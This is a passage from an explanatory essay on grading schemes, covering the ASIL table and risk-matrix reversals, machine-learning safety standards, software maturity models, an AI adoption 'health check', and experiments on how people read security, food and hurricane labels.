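A lookup table turns the three grades into a letter, with the same results as adding them: a total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A hazard with a total of 6 or less needs only ordinary quality management. Of the 36 possible combinations, 18 get no letter, eight are A, six are B, three are C and one is D.

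The following invented hazards all add up to 8:

| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A powered tailgate closes on someone's hand | S1 | E4: people load luggage all the time | C3: too quick to avoid | B |
| The engine gradually loses power in traffic | S3 | E4: most driving is in traffic | C1: almost anyone can steer to the side | B |
| The stability system brakes the wrong wheel on ice | S3 | E2: icy roads are uncommon | C3: few drivers could recover | B |

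These hazards need different remedies. A weaker motor would make the tailgate less harmful, and a clear warning would help the driver who is losing power. Neither would help on ice, where the driver has no time to respond.

This sum has some basis, although adding ordinal grades is normally hard to justify. The percentages for exposure and controllability change by about a factor of ten per grade, so adding grades is roughly the same as multiplying the underlying probabilities. The engine and the stability system have equal sums because one hazard arises in far more driving, while far fewer drivers can control the other.

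Severity has no such percentages. The tailgate and the stability system differ by two grades of exposure, which is a factor of about 100, and by two grades of severity in the opposite direction. Treating them as equal implies that one fatal accident is about as bad as a hundred accidents with light or moderate injuries. Some people would find that ratio far too low, and they couldn't tell from the letter B that the ratio had affected the result.

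Engineers therefore record much more than the letter. In the hazard analysis, they describe the malfunction and the driving situation and give the three grades with reasons. They also state a safety goal, such as "the stability system must not brake the wrong wheel", and the letter applies to that goal. When engineers split a D requirement between two independent components, they may develop each to level B, but they write "B(D)" to show the original level.

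The record is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the manufacturer puts the same engine in a robotaxi at SAE level 4. Nobody on board can steer to the side of the road, so unless the automated system takes over that task, controllability for the loss of power goes from C1 to C3 and its letter rises from B to D. The other two hazards were already at C3, so their letters stay the same. A company that had kept only the letters would have to analyse all three hazards again to find the one that had changed.

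### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The ASIL table is a risk matrix with three axes. Most risk matrices have two, one for how likely an event is and one for how bad it would be, and each cell has a colour or a word such as "low". Governments, hospitals and companies use risk matrices widely. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research into whether they improve decisions and examined their mathematical properties instead.

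The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Let probability *p* and consequence *c* each run from 0 to 1, and let anything above 0.5 count as high. A risk is low if both grades are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. The matrix should reflect the expected loss, *p* × *c*.

Now suppose that worse events are less likely, in such a way that *p* = 0.75 − *c*. The expected loss is then:

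*c* × (0.75 − *c*)

A risk is low if neither *p* nor *c* exceeds 0.5, which happens when *c* is between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at both ends of that range and peaks in the middle at 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.141. For all other values of *c* up to 0.75, the risk is medium because either *p* or *c* exceeds 0.5, but the expected loss is below 0.125.

| Consequence | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
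|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Low | 0.125 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Low | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every risk rated low is therefore worse than every risk rated medium. If someone picks two risks at random along this line, there is a 4/9 chance that one is rated low and the other medium, in which case the matrix ranks them wrongly. In the other 5/9 of cases, both risks have the same rating, so the user can only guess. Overall, using the matrix gives the right order 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

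The matrix misranks these risks because their probability and consequence are negatively correlated. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal and smallest if one of them is tiny. The matrix rates the unequal pairs higher because one of their numbers is above 0.5, and the rating doesn't reflect how small the other one is. If probability and consequence are unrelated and spread evenly, many risks are high on both or low on both, and the matrix ranks those correctly. By the same calculation, the matrix then gives the right order about 76% of the time.

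A better choice of colours can't fully solve this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through Cox's more general proof, which starts from three modest requirements. Every red (top-rated) risk must be worse than every green (bottom-rated) one, a small increase in both probability and consequence must not take a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid permits. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the only pattern that meets these requirements has green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell and yellow in the rest.

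Even this pattern can put green and yellow risks in the wrong order. If the cuts are at one third and two thirds, an event that is certain to happen and has a consequence of 0.33 is green, with an expected loss of 0.33. An event with 0.34 on both scales is yellow, with an expected loss of about 0.12. This happens because lines of equal expected loss are curves that slope downwards, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical.

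### Defences of the matrix

Cox's example is extreme, since real risks seldom lie on a straight line and few organisations use only four cells. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox wrote that matrices can be "very useful" if probability and consequence are positively correlated. But he thought negative correlation might be common, because organisations often face both frequent minor events and rare disasters.

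Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on 12 infections transmissible by blood transfusion. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix put the infections in a sensible order. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium with a calculated risk of 90, while no infection rated low had a risk above 3. The researchers found reversals only after they added four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium although their risks, 0.21 and 0.50, were lower than that of one of the real infections rated low.

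This is reassuring, but 12 infections is a small sample, and the researchers assigned the severity figures by judgement. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues recommended using matrices to inform decisions but not determine them.

Their matrix probably did better than Cox's partly because its scales were logarithmic, with each grade ten times the one below. If a matrix adds two such grades, a risk with a total of 5 can be worse than one with a total of 6, but by less than a factor of ten, and it can never be worse than one with a total of 7. Cox's cut at 0.5 sets no such limit, because "low" covers everything from 0.5 down to almost zero.

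Another objection is that expected loss may be the wrong standard. A company that could survive a hundred small accidents but not a large one might reasonably worry more about the large one, even if its expected loss is lower. In that case, some of the apparent errors are correct decisions. This objection doesn't account for all of them, though, because Cox's matrix also rates frequent, trivial events too highly.

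Practitioners also value matrices for reasons unrelated to ranking. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists many limitations but finds matrices effective for presenting data and getting quick results from a workshop. Glen Alleman, who commented on the Eight to Late article, described a manned spaceflight programme that defines five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms. The programme's risk board uses the matrix to decide what work to add to the schedule. Using a matrix this way seems better than using it to rank a long list, because the board's discussion produces a record of why each risk was placed where it is.

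*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with full calculations that use ranges and probability distributions. These calculations would avoid Cox's reversal if the organisation had good data. Even when the probabilities are guesses, a calculation can show how uncertain the ranking is, which a coloured cell can't. However, calculations take more time and skill than a matrix.

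### Harm with nothing broken

Integrity levels and the ASIL table both start from a malfunction, but a car that relies on machine learning can cause harm without one. Suppose its camera works and its software runs as written, but the neural network has never encountered a pedestrian in a bulky costume and classifies him as background, so the car doesn't brake.

A higher ASIL would do little about this. Engineers could install a second computer in case the first breaks down, but if both run the same network, both will miss the pedestrian. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended widening the standard's definition of a hazard for this reason. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, since most safety techniques require engineers to examine a system part by part.

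The problem is older than machine learning. Ladkin gives the example of a pilot who can push an aircraft's nose down sharply just before landing. This is dangerous, but designers allow it because the pilot may need to avoid another aircraft. IEC 61508 calls all dangerous behaviour a "dangerous failure", which obscures that the aircraft in this case is doing what its designers intended.

ISO responded with a second standard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*. ISO published it as a preliminary specification in January 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the two standards as complementary, with ISO 26262 covering malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering insufficient performance, such as misclassified objects.

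Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known; the standard has no letter grades of its own. If tests show that the camera performs badly in low sun, that scenario is known and unsafe, and the engineers can improve the camera or switch the feature off when the sun is low. A pedestrian in a costume is an unsafe scenario that remains unknown until someone thinks of it or a test car encounters it. Engineers try to find as many of these unknown scenarios as possible and then make them safe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that engineers who take this approach accept that some situations will be missing from the training data.

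It is hard to know when to stop looking for such errors. To show that they cause serious harm less than once in 10 million hours, a carmaker would need about 30 million hours of driving without any such harm, by Ladkin's calculation. The driving would also have to resemble future use, so the carmaker might have to start again with a new version of the network.

### Newer standards for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both car standards to machine learning. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it moves the emphasis from the program code to the data and tools developers use to train a model. This is sensible, because the pedestrian went unnoticed due to a gap in the data that a code review would not have found. Like other specifications of its type, ISO/PAS 8800 must become a full standard within six years or ISO will withdraw it.

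*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also points out that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. For cars at SAE level 3, there is no established way to do this. A developer can therefore follow the specification and show that a network misses one pedestrian in 100,000 without knowing whether that is good enough. Risk thresholds for frontier AI have the same problem, because an acceptable probability of catastrophe doesn't translate directly into a score on a test.

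ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in all kinds of safety systems and grades two properties separately. The first is how well engineers can check the technology. They can develop and review class I software under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient ones for class III. The second property is how the AI is used, which ranges from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. A class III network needs no special treatment if it only recommends music to passengers, but would be very hard to justify if it controlled the brakes.

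The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the three classes. Under IEC's 2025 draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software that also meets a further specification, TS 22440. The draft doesn't extend the standard to class III software, but it notes that developers can still apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3-rated computer that runs an unrated neural network. A customer who saw only "SIL 3" would know how rarely the computer breaks down but not how often the network is wrong.

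## Maturity models for organisations

For software, a safety integrity level mostly reflects how carefully the developers worked. A *maturity model* applies this idea to a whole organisation and grades how it manages its work, regardless of what it produces. The best-known one comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. Watts Humphrey brought an early version to the institute from IBM in 1986, and the Air Force later asked it for a way to evaluate companies bidding for software contracts.

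### Five levels in a fixed order

The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993), or CMM, defines "an ordinal scale" of five levels. Each level above the first has its own key process areas, which are groups of related practices:

| Level | What the organisation does | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Initial | Improvises, so success depends on individuals | None |
| 2: Repeatable | Plans and tracks each project well enough to repeat earlier successes | Six, including planning and requirements management |
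| 3: Defined | Has one standard process, which projects adapt | Seven, including training, peer reviews, and engineering work such as design and testing |
| 4: Managed | Measures its work and sets numerical targets for quality | Two |
| 5: Optimizing | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and test improvements | Three |

The CMM is a cumulative checklist, and the order of its levels reflects a theory about which practices depend on others. A team with an impossible deadline will drop its peer reviews, so the organisation first has to learn to plan. Measurements from different projects are hard to compare if every project works differently, so a standard process comes before measurement. If defect rates swing between 2 and 20 per thousand lines of code, nobody will notice that a new tool has cut them by a tenth, so the organisation has to reduce the variation before it can tell which improvements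 work.

The institute called skipping levels "counterproductive", though it accepted that companies could benefit from adopting some higher-level practices early. Moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later step about two. The institute also described levels 4 and 5 as "relatively unknown territory". Few organisations had reached them, so it defined them partly by analogy with other industries, and they were largely conjecture when companies began using the scale.

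### One level or a grade for each process

In 2002 the institute published version 1.1 of a successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), in two forms. The *staged* representation gives an organisation one maturity level, as the CMM did. The *continuous* representation gives it a separate capability grade for each process area. According to *CMMI V1.3 and Beyond* (Phillips, 2010), both contained the same 25 areas. Later versions of the model for developers had 22.

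Version 1.3 of CMMI for Development grades capability in each process area from 0 to 3. At grade 1, people get the work done. At grade 2, they also plan and monitor it, and at grade 3, they follow a version of the organisation's standard process. A rule called equivalent staging converts these grades into a maturity level. Maturity level 2 requires at least grade 2 in seven areas. Level 3 requires grade 3 in those seven and in eleven more. Levels 4 and 5 add two areas each, also at grade 3.

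One hypothetical company is strong in testing but weak in planning, and another is the reverse. Project planning belongs to level 2, while verification and validation, which include testing, belong to level 3.

| Process areas | Strong tester | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Project planning | 1 | 3 |
| The other six areas for level 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Verification and validation | 3 | 1 |
| The other nine areas for level 3 | 3 | 3 |
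| The four areas for levels 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Maturity level** | **1** | **2** |

The profiles are incomparable, but the staged representation ranks the planner higher because planning belongs to an earlier level. The tester shares level 1 with companies that do nothing well. If it raised its planning grade from 1 to 3, it would move from level 1 to level 3, although only one of its 22 areas would have changed. A customer buying software for a medical device might still prefer the tester to the planner, even with the tester's current grades.

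The ranking makes sense if the theory is right and the tester's good practices will collapse at the first tight deadline. If the tester has kept them up through several tight deadlines, it gets a lower level because of a problem it doesn't have.

Microsoft's *Background to Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI)* says that the continuous representation lets an organisation work on the processes that matter most to its business. But it also says that the maturity level is what most managers and executives understand, so people convert the continuous profile back into a level. wibas' *Staged Representation (CMMI-DEV)*, a consultancy's copy of the CMMI text, adds that organisations do best when they work on a manageable number of areas at a time. These reasons suggest that the profile is more useful to people who have to improve the work, and the level to people who have to report on it.

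### Do the levels track results?

The most cited study, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), examined 30 software products from one large company. Products developed at higher CMM levels had better quality. The additional processes took more effort, but the better quality saved more time and effort than they added.

In an earlier paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) studied 30 products, probably the same ones, from a division that wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996. After allowing for each product's size and how ambiguous its requirements were, they found that a 1% increase in quality reduced development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%. If those rates held over a larger range, doubling quality would cut time by 27% and effort by 34%, not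 counting the time and effort spent on the processes themselves. The savings were even larger for support work, such as management and quality assurance. But each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

Better processes might catch only the easy mistakes. Over nine years, Hewlett-Packard reduced its defects per line of code to a sixth of the original rate, but critical and serious defects fell only to two fifths of their original rate. If 30 of every 100 defects had been critical or serious at the start, 12 of the remaining 17 would have been critical or serious at the end.

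In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) found the opposite pattern in 7,545 defects from a single large system, which one company developed over 20 years while rising from level 1 to level 5. The table shows the estimated share of severe defects among those found before the system went into use.

| Type of project | Level 1 | Level 5 |
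|---|---|---|
| High complexity | 66% | 45% |
| Low complexity | 61% | 60% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

The maturity level made little difference to the share of defects that were severe in small projects or those with ambiguous requirements. For an average project, one more level lowered the chance of a defect being severe by about 14 percentage points if users found it later, and by about 3 points if it was found during development. A company that writes small, simple programs therefore has much less to gain from a higher level, at least on this measure.

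An advantage of following one company is that the programming language and management structure stayed the same. Outside assessors determined the levels, and team experience and staff turnover made no significant difference. But levels mostly rose over time, so anything else that improved over those 20 years could have contributed. The company fell back to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps a little to separate the effect of the level from the passage of time.

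The researchers also had to assign distances between the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. In 1998 they used the logarithm of the level, so the step from 1 to 2 counted as much as the two steps from 2 to 4. In 2011 they counted every step equally, and a project that spent half its time at level 2 and half at level 3 scored 2.5. These choices may not affect the direction of the results, but they do affect the estimated benefit of one more level.

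According to the CMM, projects at mature organisations should also finish closer to their targets. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects at four organisations and could predict effort and development time to within about 12%, but defects only to within about 49%. They had no projects from lower levels for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the accuracy came from maturity.

### The dispute over the order

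In *The Immaturity of CMM*, James Bach (1994), who had worked on software processes at Borland, rejected the theory behind the levels. He argued that the model rested only on the experience of experts, and that other experts could draw up an equally good one from theirs. He saw no reason to leave training until level 3, since beginners need it most, or defect prevention until level 5, since Borland already reviewed its finished projects to learn from mistakes. He thought most of the practices, and perhaps all, could be useful at level 1. He considered Microsoft and other successful software companies to be at level 1.

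Bill Curtis, who helped write the CMM, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that a golf teacher can't correct a beginner's swing until the beginner can repeat it, and that the same applies to software. He denied that the model forbids higher-level practices. He was concerned that such practices, peer reviews for example, are among the first things a project drops when it gets an absurd schedule.

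Bach and Curtis also disagreed about IBM. Bach said it scored high for maturity but had mishandled an air traffic control project. Curtis answered that the project had bypassed many of IBM's standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. If so, the failure doesn't discredit the processes, but it does count against using the maturity level to choose a contractor, because the level describes the whole organisation and the customer is buying the work of one project.

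The studies by Harter and colleagues are evidence that the practices helped, but they don't show whether another order would have worked less well, because they followed a company that broadly adopted the practices in the recommended order. A better test would compare organisations that satisfied the same number of process areas but had started with different ones.

Bach also described "level envy", in which a company pursues the next level instead of better software. Curtis largely agreed. He had heard executives promise "Level 5 by 1995!" and then lower the target to 2 or 3 as the date approached. When a company wants a particular result from an assessment, its staff have a reason to hide the problems the assessment is meant to find. Although Curtis defended the levels, he added that the institute trained contractor evaluators to compare profiles of the bidders' strengths and weaknesses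 instead of scoring their levels.

Bach noticed a "curious lack of data" about failures, which makes the success stories hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 companies start improvement programmes that have no effect, and that quality happens to rise at 50 of them and fall at the other 50. If the 50 that improved continue to the next level and the rest give up, every company at the higher level will have improved. Curtis acknowledged that many organisations had made no lasting gains after an assessment, but mostly blamed poor execution or a lack of executive support. That may be true, but a theory is difficult to test if successes count as evidence for it and failures are attributed to poor execution. Curtis wrote that he would have liked a controlled experiment but had found few volunteers for the control group.

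By 1999 Bach had softened his criticism slightly. He still objected to the CMM as a philosophy, but found it "useful and benign" as a list of issues. In other words, he accepted most of the dimensions but objected to combining them into a single series of levels. He had earlier admitted that his own alternative, a framework with seven dimensions, was more complex and "therefore less marketable".

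### Tiers and profiles in cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has both tiers and profiles, but it uses "profile" to mean something closer to a list of goals than a list of grades. A NIST profile is the set of security outcomes an organisation has achieved or wants to achieve, such as being able to restore its data from backups.

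In *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues explain that the four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cybersecurity risks. An organisation chooses its tier based on its threats, legal duties and resources. In a draft of the same guide, NIST wrote that moving up is "encouraged when needed to address risks or mandates". A small charity with little sensitive data could therefore decide that Tier 2 is enough, whereas a company at CMM level 2 still has three levels to climb.

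Companies that sell security services do not always keep to this distinction. CyberSaint's *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework Implementation Tiers Explained* reports that NIST explicitly says the tiers are not a maturity model. I.S. Partners also tells customers that the framework has no formal maturity levels, but on the same page it recommends evaluating "NIST CSF 2.0 maturity levels". People evidently tend to read an ordered scale with a top level as a series of steps to climb, even when its makers say otherwise, as with the SAE driving levels.

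### AI maturity and a health check

The CMM's five stages have become a template for grading how organisations adopt AI. The Software Engineering Institute has an AI Adoption Maturity Model, and other such models cover areas like strategy, skills, data and ethics. The software researchers Jan Bosch and Helena Holmström Olsson published a five-level model in 2025. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues concluded that a single scale hides more than it shows.

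The study drew on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. One worked for a national government where about 94% of staff used generative AI while the rules for it were still being written. Yet the government's technical containment of AI was among the strongest in the study. Assigning it a single level would mean ignoring either the unfinished rules or the strong containment.

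Their replacement, a "health check", grades eight dimensions from 1 to 5 and has no total score. Five concern the system and three the organisation: its governance, its human oversight, and whether it is keeping the skills it needs. They describe the levels as "not stages of progression". The table gives the system grades for two of the organisations:

| Dimension | Driver-assistance software | Airline crew planning |
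|---|---|---|
| Authority given to AI | 2 | 2–3 |
| Assurance | 3, aiming for 5 | 3 |
| Trustworthiness of data | 4 | 3 |
| Containment of AI | 3 | 2 |
| Traceability of decisions | 3 | 3 |

The driver-assistance developer's safeguards are at least as strong as the crew planners' on every dimension, but it has the more serious shortfall. Its failures must be extremely rare, while the crew planners can measure results and correct mistakes as they go. Bosch and colleagues also record how an organisation establishes trust, for example by engineering out failures or by monitoring outcomes, because even the full profile would be misleading without that information.

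Their central hypothesis is that safeguards should match the authority an organisation gives to AI, because too few create danger and too many create needless friction. But they also write that a safety-critical organisation may need level 5 assurance with level 2 authority, and that a start-up may reasonably have level 1 assurance with level 4 authority. On the grades alone, both are badly mismatched. The hypothesis allows for differences in context, but unless researchers specify in advance which combinations count as matched in each context, they could explain away almost any result.

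The interviews are reasonable evidence that organisations differ in these eight ways, but not that better-matched organisations have fewer incidents, which Bosch and colleagues leave for later studies to test. Some of the top levels are also extrapolations, as the CMM's were in 1993. Nobody interviewed worked at an organisation that had reached level 5 for AI authority or traceability, or even level 4 for keeping skills. Higher levels also still look better on some of the scales, such as the one for skills, which runs from "eroding" to "adaptive".

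Evidence for the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) doesn't support AI maturity models. The studies by Harter and colleagues measured the effects of particular software practices at particular companies. A model that grades AI strategy or ethics on five similar levels would need its own study of whether organisations at higher levels get better results.

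## Experiments on how people read one grade or several

Supporters of single levels often argue that people find them easier to understand than profiles. Researchers have tested this on shoppers and coastal residents, using labels for connected devices, food labels and hurricane warnings. The results depended heavily on what the researchers asked people to do with the grades.

### Security labels for connected devices

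Connected devices such as cameras and smart televisions vary widely in how well they resist hackers, and buyers can rarely tell which are safer. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, tested three kinds of label on 2,918 British adults. One was a grade from A to G, like an energy label, and another was a seal of approval. The third listed separate facts, including how long the maker would provide security updates and whether the device shared personal data.

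Each participant saw one version of one label and made 20 imaginary buying decisions, each time choosing one of three devices or none. The devices differed in price and features, and only some had the label.

| Label | Odds ratio for choosing the device | Average guess at the chance that it could be hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 58% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 44% |
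| Good facts and a security icon | 5.46 | 49% |
| Good facts | 5.21 | 51% |
| Bad facts | 2.09 | 55% |

The odds ratio compares a labelled device with an otherwise identical one that has no label. A ratio of 3, for example, would turn an even choice into a 75% chance of choosing the labelled device.

Labels with good facts attracted buyers more than an A did. But a security label should also put people off insecure devices, and the grades did this better. A G made people slightly less likely to choose a device, though the effect was clear only for cameras. A label with bad facts still doubled the odds that people would choose the device. The odds ratio for an A was 4.2 times that for a G, but the ratio for good facts was 2.5 times that for bad ones. This comparison slightly favours the grades, because G is the worst possible grade and the bad facts could have been worse.

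*Stay Smart* (Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, 2022) reports a similar trial with 5,943 adults, run to help design a national label. One group saw labels that rated overall security with one to four shields. Two other groups saw the date until which the maker guaranteed updates, one with an icon and the other in plain text. The shields made people 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device than if it had no label, and the dates made them at least 13 points more likely.

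People understood the dates better than the shields. Of those who saw the shields, 80% knew that more shields meant better security, but 56% read the ordinal scale as a ratio scale, thinking that four shields meant a device was four times as secure as one. About half also thought that one shield meant poor security, when it meant that the device met a baseline standard. Of those who saw a date, 85% understood it, though a third thought it included an extended warranty. The trial compared a summary with a single fact, so it doesn't show how people would have read a full profile.

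In both experiments, some people seem to have responded more to the presence of a label than to its content. In the Australian trial, showing the icon with an update date that had already passed made people 4 points more likely to choose a device. According to techpartner.news' *Australia launches voluntary cyber security labelling pilot for smart devices* (2026), the government has started a pilot with real products, which could eventually provide evidence from real purchases.

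Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested understanding more directly in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*. They asked 500 Americans to pick the most secure of four light bulbs, of four cameras and of four thermostats, and repeated the task with each of four labels.

| Label | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One to five locks | 88% | 19 seconds |
| List of separate facts | 52% | 48 seconds |
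| Bronze, silver, gold, platinum or diamond | 46% | 20 seconds |
| Seal of approval | 21% | 22 seconds |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The lock and metal labels each give a single grade, yet people were right almost twice as often with the locks. Three locks out of five is easy to recognize as a middling grade, while not everyone knows that diamond ranks above platinum. How a grade is presented can therefore matter more than whether there is one grade or several. Caven and colleagues designed the five-lock label themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

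The locks and the list of facts also came with a code that participants could scan for more details. Participants used these codes 42 times in about 12,000 opportunities. A summary with the profile one click away may therefore work much like a summary alone. Similarly, many buyers of certified software looked at the assurance level on its Common Criteria certificate and never read the Security Target.

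### Letters, stars and traffic lights on food

*Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) asked 12,015 people in 12 countries to rank three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality. Participants ranked them first without labels and then with one of five labels. The odds ratios below compare the improvement from each label with the improvement from plain numbers.

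| Label | Odds ratio | Increase in correct rankings of pizzas, cakes and cereals |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score: one coloured letter | 3.07 | 47%, 229%, 95% |
| Traffic lights: a colour for each nutrient | 1.77 | 30%, 143%, 50% |
| Health Star Rating: one number of stars | 1.37 | 19%, 87%, 46% |
| Warning symbol: only nutrients above a limit | 1.28 | 13%, 92%, 40% |
| Reference Intakes: plain numbers for each nutrient | 1 | 12%, 17%, 27% |

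The single letter came first in every country, but the stars, also a single grade, did worse overall than the traffic lights. Colour probably explains part of this, since the two best labels were the only coloured ones. Two of the five researchers had helped develop Nutri-Score, which is another reason for independent tests.

The task also suited a summary label, because Egnell and colleagues chose foods that every label would show as clearly different in quality. This largely avoided comparisons that were hard to settle, such as one between a food with more salt and another with more sugar. Yet about 40% of the packaged foods that Americans buy are high in one of saturated fat, salt and added sugar but low in another, according to Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA*.

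Lemmon and colleagues included such foods in a trial with 13,929 American adults. They compared two ways of presenting a profile but did not test a single grade. Some labels rated all three nutrients as low, medium or high, while others flagged only those that were high.

Products like sugary drinks seemed healthier to people who saw all three ratings than to people who saw a separate flag for each high nutrient. The two "low" ratings seem to have partly offset the "high" one. If so, readers were combining the ratings themselves, and a profile can obscure a bad grade much as an average can. People choosing a snack also picked foods high in these nutrients at least 5 percentage points less often with the flags than with any other label.

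The full ratings had advantages too. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed a black-and-white version with percentages. Removing the percentages and printing "high" in red raised the share of people who correctly picked the healthiest nutrient profile by 5.4 percentage points and the least healthy by 3.3 points. The separate flags raised the share who correctly picked the least healthy by only 1.7 points compared with the same proposal.

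### Hurricane categories

American forecasters use the Saffir-Simpson scale, which rates hurricanes from category 1 to 5 by wind speed alone. But wind causes 8% of hurricane deaths in the United States, while storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) causes 49% and rain causes 27%. Hurricane Katrina was only category 3 when it caused catastrophic flooding in 2005.

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, compared this scale with the newer Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. The new scale gives wind, surge and rain a category each. The overall category is usually the highest of the three, but it can be one higher, up to 6, if two severe hazards coincide. This partly accounts for combined risks, which the highest-grade rule ignores.

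The two scales differ both in which hazards they include and in how many grades they show. Two of the invented storms from the experiment show why this distinction matters:

| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | Overall category on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Psi | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Including surge and rain raises both storms to category 5, but only the separate grades show that Phi mainly threatens people near the shore while Psi could flood towns far inland.

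Mol and colleagues showed 4,000 residents of Atlantic and Gulf coast states warnings for ten such storms. All the warnings gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half the participants also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, and the other half saw the three new categories and the overall category.

People who saw the new scale correctly identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 out of ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the others. Someone who always answered "wind" would have been right twice. The marking was strict. A more flexible standard doubled the scores, but people who saw the new scale still did better. The separate categories probably explain most of this difference, because an overall category doesn't show which hazard is worst.

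The effect on evacuation was mixed. For the four storms that the new scale placed at least two categories higher, people were slightly more willing to leave (4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1). This could be due to the higher overall category, the separate grades or both. Testing them separately would have required a group that saw only the new overall category.

For the two storms with the same overall category on both scales, people who saw the new scale were less willing to leave (2.7) than people who saw the old one (3.1). Here the separate grades are the likely cause. Mol and colleagues suggest that a surge of eight feet sounds frightening until people learn that it is only category 2. The "low" ratings on food had a similar effect. Being less willing to leave could be dangerous, because one of the two storms was category 3, the level at which people often decide to evacuate.

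Better understanding also led to little change in precautions. Of the four storms with much higher categories on the new scale, people who saw that scale planned to use sandbags for an average of 3.24, compared with 3.16 for those who saw only the wind category. This difference did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance. People who identified rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely to plan on sandbags, but this is a correlation, and they may have been more careful in general.

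### Ranking and choosing a precaution

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments set different tasks. Egnell and Caven asked people to rank items or pick the best one, and a single grade provides the ranking. People given separate facts had to weigh them first, and were counted right only if their order matched the researchers'. A shopper who cared most about privacy could have had good reasons to choose a different "most secure" camera. Mol, by contrast, asked about the main hazard, which people could not learn from the overall category.

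If a town has only one evacuation plan, a storm's overall category may be enough to decide whether to use it. But a resident choosing between window shutters and sandbags needs to know whether to expect wind or flooding.

The best presentation also depends on whether one property can be decisive. A category 5 surge can kill people even when the wind is weak, so a warning should make the surge hard to miss. Flagging only the dangerous properties does this by leaving out the reassuring grades. Sometimes the decisive property depends on the reader, since someone with high blood pressure may need to avoid a salty soup even if it gets a good overall letter grade.

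### Readers who judge AI systems

None of these experiments tested specialists. In Caven's survey, only 34% of participants could identify the meaning of "brute force protection", so the list of facts probably did worse than it would have with security engineers. But even professionals who work with CVSS scores disagree about the profiles behind them, and nobody has tested whether a few "low" grades would reassure a regulator as they reassured shoppers.

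Regulators and engineers also have more time. Caven's participants took a median of 32 seconds with the list of facts and 10 seconds with the locks. The extra 22 seconds matter to someone buying a light bulb but not to an official who has weeks to assess a new AI model. They could also matter to a company that has to sort 10,000 AI agents, because they would add up to about 61 hours.

The effect sizes therefore probably don't apply to AI. The difference between the tasks still applies, because it depends on what information the grades contain. Even an expert can't tell from an overall level which safeguards a model needs.

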